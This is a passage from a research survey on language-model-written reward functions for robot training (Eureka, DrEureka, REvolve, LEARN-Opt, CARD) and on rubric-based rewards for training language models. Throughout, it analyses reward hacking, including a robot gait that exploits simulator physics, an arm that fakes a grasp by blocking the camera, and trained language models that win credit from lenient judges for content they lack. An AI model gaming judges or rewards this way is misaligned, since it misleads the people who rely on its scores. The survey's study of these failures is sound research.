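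Reporting only peak scores, as Ma and colleagues did for Eureka, can hide a late collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that it also tends to overstate performance. On the cabinet task, direct training with the extra budget looks nearly as good as the warm-up by peak score (0.339 against 0.389), but its final score is less than an eighth as high.

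Unstable learning is at least as plausible an explanation for that collapse as reward hacking, because the collapse happened to agents trained only on the task-faithful reward, which should leave the least room for exploitation.

Someone who needs only one working agent can save the best checkpoint and ignore the later ones. This is a reasonable defence against both problems, as long as the score used to pick the checkpoint measures what the designer wants. It helps less when someone wants to reuse the reward, because the next agent may train for longer or learn faster, and so go past the point where the first one performed best.

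## DrEureka: rewards that worked in simulation and failed on a robot

A score computed in a simulator may not measure what the designer wants when the agent has to control a real robot. In June 2024, much the same team that had built Eureka published *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4 write rewards for a four-legged robot, trained the agents entirely in simulation, and then ran them on the real robot. The agent trained on the original Eureka method's reward was fast in simulation but fell on its face at the start of the real track.

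### How the score selects against safety

The robot was a Unitree Go1, which has 12 joints, and it had to move forward at 2 metres per second. At each step, the fitness score F was

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25),

where v is the forward speed. F is highest at exactly 2 m/s and ignores everything else, including posture and strain on the motors.

Ma and colleagues argue that an agent in simulation can often raise such a score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on torque, the turning force at the joints, discourages over-exertion but may lower F. Because Eureka keeps the reward with the highest F, it tends to favour rewards without such penalties.

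Suppose an agent can learn either a violent gait or a gentle one. Reward A depends only on speed, and reward B equals reward A minus 0.001 times the squared torque.

| Gait | Speed score | Squared torque | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 0.95 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Gentle | 0.85 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Training on A produces the violent gait, and training on B produces the gentle one. If F is the speed score, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.85, so GPT-4 bases the next 16 candidates on A. Those candidates will lack the torque penalty unless GPT-4 happens to add it again.

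Scores in other simulators have the same weakness. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for a walking or crawling humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much, so the fault lay in the score rather than in a quirk of training.

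### An instruction instead of a penalty

DrEureka's remedy was a longer task description. Plain Eureka's prompt described the task only as running forward at exactly 2 m/s. The new prompt added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady and stable. It also included requirements for a torso height of about 0.34 metres, a level body, and legs that move smoothly and stay away from their joint limits.

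Engineers often adjust the reward by hand instead. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026), for example, increased the penalty on abrupt changes of action for policies that would control a real aircraft. Ma and colleagues decided against adding penalties to a finished reward because somebody has to define each one, and because this ignores how the penalties interact with the other terms. Too large a penalty can make an agent overcautious, as may have happened with Yuan and Huang's pick-and-place arm. With the instruction, GPT-4 weighs all the terms together, and the loop tests each reward with its safety terms already in place. Ma and colleagues did not test adding the penalties afterward, so they have only their argument to support this choice.

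The final rewards from the two prompts look quite different. Without the instruction, GPT-4 wrote

exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖,

where Δa is the change between consecutive actions and ω is how fast the body rotates. With the instruction, it wrote a product of five factors:

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|z − 0.34|) × exp(−5u) × L × exp(−0.1‖Δa‖).

Here z is the height of the torso, u measures how far the body tilts, and L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. The last four factors follow the wording of the instruction almost phrase by phrase. Because the factors multiply, extra speed can't make up for bad posture. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39% at any speed.

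Plain Eureka's reward included safety terms and penalised abrupt actions more heavily. The penalty for a change of size 1 is 0.25 under the first formula and at most about 0.1 under the second. Smoothness therefore doesn't explain why one reward worked on the robot and the other didn't. The first formula has no terms for height, tilt or joint limits. Selection may have discarded candidates with such terms, or GPT-4 may never have generated them without being prompted to. Ma and colleagues don't report how many candidates contained them, so their argument about selection is plausible but untested.

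### Results on the real robot

DrEureka also uses domain randomisation, which trains an agent under varied physics, such as different friction and motor strength, so that it doesn't rely on one exact setting. A script first tests how far each setting can change before an agent trained under normal physics fails. GPT-4 then chooses ranges within those limits. Ma and colleagues generated 16 sets of ranges and tested the resulting policies on a 5-metre track.

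| Reward | Varied physics | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human design | Chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 without the script's limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

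Neither agent in the first two rows trained under varied physics, so the rows differ only in the reward. The instruction therefore enabled the robot to walk at 1.21 m/s instead of falling over.

In simulation, the order was reversed. Plain Eureka's agent reached 1.83 m/s and DrEureka's reached 1.70 m/s, according to an appendix. At those speeds, F is about 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so F clearly favoured the reward that failed on the robot. Plain Eureka's agent had learned to move with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground.

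The experiment is strong evidence about these two rewards but weaker evidence about the two prompts, because each prompt produced only one final reward. Another search without the instruction might have found a reward that worked. The instruction also combined a general warning about the real world with specific design advice, such as the torso height, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

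DrEureka's lead over the human design seems to come mostly from the varied physics. With the physics ranges that people had chosen, the generated and human rewards performed about the same, reaching 1.35 and 1.32 m/s. The comparison isn't perfect, since the human-designed agent had trained for a range of speeds. In simulation, agents learned little from the human reward unless the target speed rose gradually during training, but they learned from the generated reward without this help. The 1.83 m/s somewhat overstates DrEureka's performance because Ma and colleagues picked the best policy after testing all 16 on the robot. They list the lack of a way to choose a policy in advance as a limitation.

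Safety terms don't guarantee safe movement. The agents in the last row trained on the same reward as DrEureka's successful ones, yet 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. A failure on a real robot therefore doesn't prove that the reward was bad. The final reward doesn't penalise torque, although torque was the main example in Ma and colleagues' argument. Torque on the real robot depended partly on the physics used in training. Agents trained under the full ranges from the script's test exerted more torque at the hips than agents trained under GPT-4's narrower ranges.

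### Does exploiting a simulator count as reward hacking?

Ma and colleagues say the dragging gait "exploits the simulation", which makes it reward hacking by the plain definition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case: agents playing hide-and-seek used a bug in the physics software to surf on boxes and get past the other team's forts. The designers had wanted strategies that a person might try and that didn't rely on faulty physics.

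One can object that the simulator's physics was at fault, not the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs and reward hacking as separate problems. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds how much performance can change in the real world, using separate quantities for errors in a simulator's rewards and errors in its physics. Researchers who transfer policies to robots also have their own term, "simulation optimization bias", which *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses for the gap between the true best policy and the one found from simulated samples. The distinction matters because a designer can fix a loophole by rewriting the reward but may need a better simulator to fix faulty physics.

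One way to tell reward hacking from errors in the simulation is to apply the same reward to what happened on the real robot. A robot lying still earns about 0.14 per step from the speed term in plain Eureka's reward, compared with 0.99 at the speed it had reached in simulation. The fall would therefore have scored poorly, which supports the objection that the simulation was at fault. But the robot was already dragging its hip in simulation, where anyone watching could have rejected the gait. Even with perfect physics, F would have given a high score to a gait nobody wanted. The gait is therefore a case of reward hacking, while errors in the simulated physics probably contributed to the fall.

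The two problems are linked, because some movements are harder to simulate than others. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the idea that simulators are accurate for some behaviours, such as slow and stable gaits, and inaccurate for very dynamic ones. These methods search only for behaviours that the simulator reproduces accurately. Reward terms for height and posture may likewise have kept DrEureka's robot away from movements that worked only in simulation.

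### Hazards that nobody named

An instruction covers only the hazards that someone thought to mention. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives an example from a simulated humanoid with a conventional reward. Bora had removed the penalty on turning at the waist because it came from the settings for a different robot. The waist joint then sat at its 45-degree limit on every step. This policy looked better than the corrected one on every logged statistic, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. If no reward term covers a joint, even a slight advantage can push it in one direction until it reaches its limit. DrEureka's factor for joint limits might not have caught this, because it penalises a joint only for going past its limit.

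Contact force is another hazard that is easy to miss. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

GPT-4 may also fail to penalise a hazard that the instruction does mention. In a second DrEureka task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube, and the instruction asked for smooth movement. The final reward penalises movement of the cube away from its place and of the fingers away from their starting position, but not abrupt finger movements.

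The same task shows how a generated reward can undo a precaution. The simulator sometimes measured extreme rotation speeds, so the instruction included a suggested speed of around 0.25 radians per second, and F stops rising at that speed. GPT-4's reward keeps rising beyond it, to a maximum of 1.25, which is five times the reward at the suggested speed. The printed code therefore rewards faster rotation, although Ma and colleagues state that the agent gets no explicit reward for it. The results show no apparent harm. The best policy turned the real cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds without dropping it, compared with 3.24 for the human design.

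Refinement can also strengthen a safety term when safer behavior raises the score. In a third task, the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball, and F was the time it stayed up. GPT-4 first gave the penalty for abrupt actions a weight of 0.1, then raised it to 0.5 after reading the training report, and the final reward uses 1.0. Smooth movement presumably helps a robot stay on a ball, so the loop could raise the score without dropping the penalty.

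On its project web page, *DrEureka* (2024) suggests giving the language model feedback from failures on the real robot. That could reveal hazards nobody had named, but only after the robot had run into them.

### Later tests on real robots

Few studies since then have tested generated rewards on real robots. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, used a model that watches videos of each trained agent and describes how its movement differs from the request. They trained an agent in simulation to make a four-legged robot trot, then compared it on the real robot with the manufacturer's controller and an agent trained on a hand-written reward, in seven or eight trials each. Their agent kept the diagonal trot and had the most regular stepping rhythm of the three. But the hardware test included only one agent trained on a generated reward, so it doesn't show whether the video feedback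 helped the gait transfer.

Other work stops before that stage. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports results only from simulation and lists this as a limitation. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), the researchers recorded a real robot while a person steered it, then checked whether generated rewards scored successful recordings above failed ones. One-shot rewards did so for only about 54% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while rewards written with the researchers' method did so for 96.5%. This test can't show whether an agent would find a loophole in the rewards, because no agent trained on them.

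*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to a robot. It cites one such measurement for programs that control a robot directly, which succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 in reality. It also mentions ARCHIE, a 2025 system in which a language model wrote both the reward and the test for success. ARCHIE's developers later demonstrated the tasks on a real robot. If the reward and the test share a mistake, the test won't reveal it.

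## REvolve and LEARN-Opt: who scores the agent when no score exists

In ARCHIE, a language model writes the test for success, but Eureka and most of its successors need a person to write the fitness score F. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could write a good fitness score could arguably write a good reward just as easily. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), about a racing game, raises the same objection.

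Some tasks are easier to score than others. A fitness score only has to measure whether a result is good, while a reward also has to guide an untrained agent towards it. One line of code can check whether a drawer is open, even though that line makes a poor training reward. Many methods still rely on such scores, including *R^2E* (2026), which picks its final reward by a task metric or success rate. But careful driving and natural running are much harder to reduce to a formula.

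Hazra and colleagues wrote scores for their three tasks as a comparison, and two of them show why such tasks are hard to score. The researchers told GPT-4 that a simulated humanoid should run like a human, but their score is just its average forward speed, or zero if it falls within 1,000 steps. The score for a simulated car covers its speed, its distance from the planned path and collisions. In a test area with heavy moving traffic, agents trained on REvolve's best reward scored 0.68, close to a human driver's 0.75, even though the agents lasted 135 steps on average and the human drove for all 1,000. The score presumably averages over the steps actually driven, so a crash that ends the drive early lowers it only a little.

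### People as the fitness score

REvolve replaces F with human judgement. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards for a task, and an agent trains on each. Ten volunteers then watch 20 pairs of videos each, with each video lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and pick the better video in each pair or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what the agent did well or badly, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward.

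The Elo system, designed for ranking chess players, turns the choices into scores. Every agent starts at 1,500. If agents A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating a higher-rated agent therefore earns more points than beating a lower-rated one.

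The program keeps a population of rewards, divided into 13 groups. To create a new reward, it chooses at random between mutation, in which GPT-4 changes one component of an existing reward, and crossover, in which GPT-4 combines components from two. It then picks a group, favouring those with high average ratings. Rewards with higher ratings are more likely to be used in either operation. Once an agent has trained on the new reward and the volunteers have judged it, the reward joins the group if its rating is at least the group's average. Occasionally a reward moves to another group. A mediocre reward with one good component can therefore contribute to later ones, whereas Eureka would have discarded it.

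The search runs for seven generations of 16 rewards each and uses 1,400 human comparisons in total. Computing is the greater burden. One generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so Hazra and colleagues ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

One of their examples shows how a comment can supply something the score lacks. The volunteers approved of a car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering. Its reward included a smoothness bonus of

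exp(−k × s/0.1),

where s measures how much the last four steering commands varied and k is a constant. GPT-4 squared the ratio s/0.1. With k = 1, the bonus for a slight variation of 0.05 rises from 0.61 to 0.78, while the bonus for a variation of 0.2 falls from 0.14 to 0.02. The new formula tolerates small corrections and penalises swerving more heavily, as GPT-4 had said it would. The hand-written driving score has no term for smooth steering, so a search guided by that score would have had no direct reason to make this change.

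### What fresh evaluators preferred

Hazra and colleagues then asked new evaluators to compare the best agents from each method. They had run two versions of both REvolve and Eureka, one with human choices and comments and the other with the hand-written score and an automatic training report. In the third task, a robot hand had to unlatch and open a door.

| Source of the agent | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
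|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, guided by people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, guided by the score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, guided by people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, guided by the score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The Elo formula converts these gaps into preference rates. In driving, REvolve with human guidance leads the ordinary, score-guided Eureka by 164 points, so evaluators should prefer it about 72% of the time. On the humanoid task, it leads the human-guided Eureka by 29 points, which corresponds to only 54%. The human driver leads REvolve by 11 points, or 52%.

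Small rating gaps mean little, because a single comparison between two equally rated agents can move them 32 points apart. The winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. REvolve's lead over the human-guided Eureka on the humanoid is smaller than that 32-point gap. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the human-guided version of both methods has the higher rating on all three tasks. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' user study of the humanoid.

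The human-guided versions had an advantage in this test because their rewards had already been selected using people's preferences. The hand-written score favours the versions without human guidance, but the human-guided versions did better on that too. REvolve's best humanoid reward produced an average speed of 5.67 with human guidance and 4.71 without. In driving, the best scores were 0.84 with human guidance and 0.81 without.

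This is surprising, since the score-guided search selected for these numbers. Hazra and colleagues suggest that automatic feedback was too sparse on the humanoid and hand tasks, whereas people could describe what was wrong. If so, human judgement helped GPT-4 write better rewards and helped the search choose among them. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the human-guided versions received both people's choices and their comments. With two seeds, the smaller differences may also be luck. Human guidance doesn't always raise the score, since it made Ma and colleagues' humanoid slower.

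*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) used REvolve as a baseline in a different driving simulator. The standard version of REvolve completed 83% of routes without a collision, compared with 63% for the automatic version and 73% for the best expert-written reward. But the 83% has a standard deviation of 24 points over three seeds. *DriveMind* describes the standard version only as a search through code written by a language model, so it isn't clear whether people judged any of the agents.

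### A winning reward with a reversed sign

Hazra and colleagues recommend rewards written as code over learned rewards, partly because people can read the code, which matters for driving. Their best driving reward, printed in an appendix, shows why people should read such code.

The car is supposed to drive at between 9 and 10.5 metres per second. The code first calculates a number x, which is 1 at the ideal speed of 9.75, about 0.57 at either end of the range, and −1 outside it. The speed component is then

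2 / (1 + exp(x/0.5)).

The usual version of this formula has a minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the component falls as x rises. A car at the ideal speed gets 0.24, while one outside the target range gets 1.76.

The code adds up to 1 for staying close to the planned path and up to 0.5 for smooth steering, then caps the total at 1. At 8 metres per second, the speed component alone reaches the cap, so the car earns the maximum at every step however it steers and wherever it is on the road, as long as it doesn't crash. At the ideal speed, even a car with perfectly steady steering would have to stay within about 13 cm of the path to earn as much.

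This reward is open to hacking, but the agent trained on it scored 0.84 and impressed the evaluators. The penalty for crashing may have been enough to keep the car on the road, or the printed code may differ from the code that ran. Neither the hand-written score nor the evaluators would have caught a car that drove slightly too slowly, because the score gives full marks for any speed from 8 to 11.5 metres per second, and people watching a video can hardly tell 29 kilometres per hour from 35.

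### Behaviour that only looks right

People judging from video can also mistake a trick for success. The best-known case comes from an earlier method developed at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had people choose between two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward during training.

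In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers used this method to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

Better video can't reveal everything, though. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalties for large torques from their simulated robots' rewards because people choosing between clips can't see torque. REvolve's evaluators would have had the same trouble noticing a humanoid that over-exerts its motors. Longer clips do help with some problems. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing. But even a 40-second video will probably miss a fault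 that occurs once in fifty drives.

REvolve puts less pressure on agents to fool the evaluators than the 2017 method, which trained the agent directly on predicted human approval, so every update pushed it towards whatever looked good. REvolve's agents train on reward functions written in code, and the evaluators only choose among the finished agents, about 112 in a full search. An agent would have to arrive at deceptive behaviour while pursuing some other reward. If one did, however, the evaluators would rate it highly and GPT-4 would build on its reward function. Hazra and colleagues didn't test for this.

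REvolve also collects new judgements in every generation, and the earlier work suggests this is important. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

### Measures written by the language model

LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls presented in November 2025 in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, does not need people to score the agent. The user describes the system and the objective in plain language, for example "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and the language model works out how to measure success.

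The model first reads the description and lists what quantity each number in the simulator's data represents. It then uses this list to write eight reward functions. An agent trains on each, and the program records the agent's states and actions in a table.

The model then plans an evaluation by describing what good behaviour would look like and then proposing a numerical measure of it. Further calls turn this plan into two Python functions, one that calculates the measure from the table and one that ranks the agents by it. LEARN-Opt repeats the planning and coding three times to create a council of three analyzers. Each analyzer votes for the agent it ranks highest, and the majority decides. LEARN-Opt returns the winning reward and its measurements to the model, which writes eight variations. It uses the same council in all five rounds of refinement.

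Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Eureka used measures that the researchers had written. They trained four agents with new random seeds on each final reward and compared all the results using those same measures. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt that used their measures instead of the council's.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka: best / average run | LEARN-Opt: best / average run | LEARN-Opt with human-written measures: best / average run |
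|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 3.38 / 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |

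LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks, even though LEARN-Opt never saw the measures used in the comparison. But the average run of either method was worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The small model and short search may explain why Eureka did so much worse here than in its own paper. For the cabinet task, Cardenoso and Caarls blame a mismatch between the objective and the source code that Eureka received.

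LEARN-Opt recommends running the method several times and taking the best result, but someone still has to know which result is best. The researchers used their own measures to pick the best of the ten runs. A user without such a measure could watch the ten agents, much as REvolve's evaluators do. Otherwise, the user would have to expect a result closer to the average.

Performance also depended on the seed. With LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward, the drawer stayed open for 82% of steps with the seed used in the search, but for at most 52% with new seeds. This drop matters mainly to someone who wants to reuse the reward.

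### Errors with a common cause

In LEARN-Opt, as in ARCHIE, one language model writes both the reward and the measure, so a single misreading of the task can make both wrong. Rubrics that language models write for grading other models carry a similar risk.

Such an error can start in the list that LEARN-Opt makes at the beginning. If the model mislabels the cart's position as the pole's angle, the generated function rewards the agent for keeping the cart centred instead of the pole upright. The measure uses the same mislabelled column, so it counts a centred cart as a balanced pole.

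Voting protects against errors that arise separately in each measure. If each of the three measures had an independent 20% chance of being faulty, two or more would be faulty only about 10% of the time. But if the same mistake in the list or the description affects all three, the vote will select the wrong agent.

The results with human-written measures show how much the council's judgement hurt performance. On the ant task, these measures raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. So poor measures probably caused many of the bad runs on these two tasks. On the humanoid and cabinet tasks the averages hardly changed, and on the cart task the average got worse, so most of the problems there must have had other causes.

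These figures don't show whether the reward and the measure shared their errors, because a measure can be poor for reasons unrelated to the reward. A direct test would compare measures from the model that wrote the rewards with measures from a different but equally capable model. Cardenoso and Caarls came close to this when they tried seven combinations of models. Only one combination's best humanoid reward beat the default, and there GPT-4.1 nano wrote the rewards while the larger GPT-4.1 mini handled the evaluation. Using a separate model for evaluation may have helped, but that model was also stronger, and a single success may be luck.

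Cardenoso and Caarls also used 150 recorded sets of results to check how often the council chose the agent that scored best on their own measures. Agreement rose as they added analyzers, up to about three, but fell when each analyzer used more measures. They chose three analyzers with one measure each, so they used human-written measures to help tune a system designed to work without them.

A council can disagree with the human measures without being wrong. For the ant and the humanoid, those measures cover only forward speed. A council that also considered posture might choose an agent that runs more naturally but more slowly, and this choice would count as an error in the comparison. Measuring only speed also prevents the study from detecting reward hacking that makes an agent faster.

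### Checking a reward on recorded attempts

All these methods train an agent before judging its reward, and they usually train many. *RF-Agent* (2026), a later search method in the same family as Eureka and REvolve, lists this repeated training as a limitation. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system built around GPT-4 that avoids some of this training by testing each revised reward on attempts an earlier agent has already made.

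CARD first trains an agent on GPT-4's initial reward and records its attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD uses the new code to calculate an average reward per step for every recorded attempt:

(1/T) × Σ γᵗrₜ,

where T is the number of steps, γ the discount factor and rₜ the reward at step t. Ideally, the lowest average among the successes is above the highest among the failures. In practice, CARD accepts the reward if it orders successes above failures at least about 80% of the time. Otherwise it skips the training and tells GPT-4 how often the order was right, with details of two attempts.

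Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks with five seeds. CARD matched or beat Eureka and the other generated rewards on all 12, and beat the expert-written reward on three. It used about 14,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), while Eureka used about 663,000.

In a door-unlocking task, the check seems to have led to a useful repair. GPT-4's first revision, based on the training results, made no difference. GPT-4 then received feedback that successful attempts should earn more than failed ones. In its second revision, it added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. Yuan and Huang's one-shot sliding reward had lacked such a bonus. As in their study, though, the old reward may only have been hard to learn from.

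A third revision of the reward helped on two of the harder tasks but considerably reduced success on two others. Sun and colleagues suspect that once a reward works well, further edits are likely to introduce unwanted changes.

CARD still needs someone to supply the test that marks an attempt as a success. If the first agent never succeeds, CARD also has no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones.

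Averaging reward over steps creates another gap. Sun and colleagues use the average because failed attempts often last longer and would otherwise collect more reward. But an agent maximises the total, so it can exploit the reward function by making an attempt last longer. The flat bonus for forward steps in the DoorKey puzzle would pass the check despite this problem. Ignoring the discount, an agent that solves the puzzle in 18 steps earns at least 0.05 per step, while one that circles for all 640 steps earns at most 0.02. The check would therefore rank the successful agent higher, even though the circling agent collects several times as much reward in total. Comparing totals would have exposed the problem, provided that the recorded attempts included one with a circling agent.

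## Rubrics and checkers that language models write for training other models

REvolve and LEARN-Opt deal with tasks that have no fitness score, which is also common when the agent in training is itself a language model. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether medical advice is sound or an explanation is clear. Developers therefore often have one language model write the reward for another, as a rubric, a set of tests for code, or another checking program.

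Models trained on rewards from rubrics and checkers that language models write game those rewards. Revising a rubric during training seems to help when the reviser has a reliable answer to compare against, but can make the trained model worse when it doesn't.

### How a rubric or a test becomes a number

A rubric for training is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. Another language model, the judge, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate the reward as

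R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults.

In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Suppose the rubric had three more criteria. Answer A explains the limewater test and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Answer B explains the test and adds a needless remark about how calcium carbonate behaves in acid.

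| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions limewater turning milky | 9 | Met | Met |
| Explains that calcium carbonate forms | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Includes facts the user doesn't need | −5 | Not met | Met |

With the original criterion alone, both answers score 9/9 = 1. With all four criteria, A scores 15/15 = 1 and B scores (9 + 3 − 5)/15, or about 0.47.

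The remark about specificity is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues present it as a merit missing from the short rubric. The third criterion would train a model to make this false claim even if the judge applied the criterion perfectly.

Adding up points also lets a model miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes. For example, two extra criteria for clear language and tidy layout, at 5 points each, would together be worth more than the limewater criterion.

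Code tests are simpler to convert into rewards. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes two ways to do it. One gives a reward of 1 only if a program passes every test, and the other gives a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second. A checking program can return any number its code calculates.

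Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that a single grading mistake can therefore reverse whether training encourages or discourages an answer. For example, four answers might average 0.5, and one of them might score 0.6, including 0.2 for something it doesn't contain. Training would make that answer more likely, even though its correct score of 0.4 is below the corrected group average of 0.45.

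### Credit for missing content

In the key-and-door puzzles, the simulator recorded whether the agent had reached the green square. Open-ended answers have no comparable check, so researchers usually rely on a stronger judge that is not used in training. They could train with the stronger judge too, but training needs a grade for every answer, and in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) that judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

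A reward of this kind can fail because the rubric leaves something out or because the judge misapplies it. To test for misapplied criteria, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that the training judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. The judge should then have withdrawn the credit, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content, the two judges kept the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the judges' decisions evidently depended little on whether it was there.

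When Fan and Yoon trained a model with these judges, its reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell. The rubrics came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote, so a carefully written rubric did not prevent the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more direct evidence of cause, because its researchers planted known biases in a judge and the models they trained learned to exploit them.

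### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

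Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected. They also had models that were not shown the rubric compare answers from before and after training, using a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
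| Judge's agreement with the panel's majority | Medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | Medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| | Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

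The rising share of rejected credits slightly exaggerates the trend. As training goes on, a model has fewer unmet criteria left that it can actually satisfy, so rejected credits would make up a growing share even if their number stayed the same. The gap between training reward and the panel's scores doesn't have this problem.

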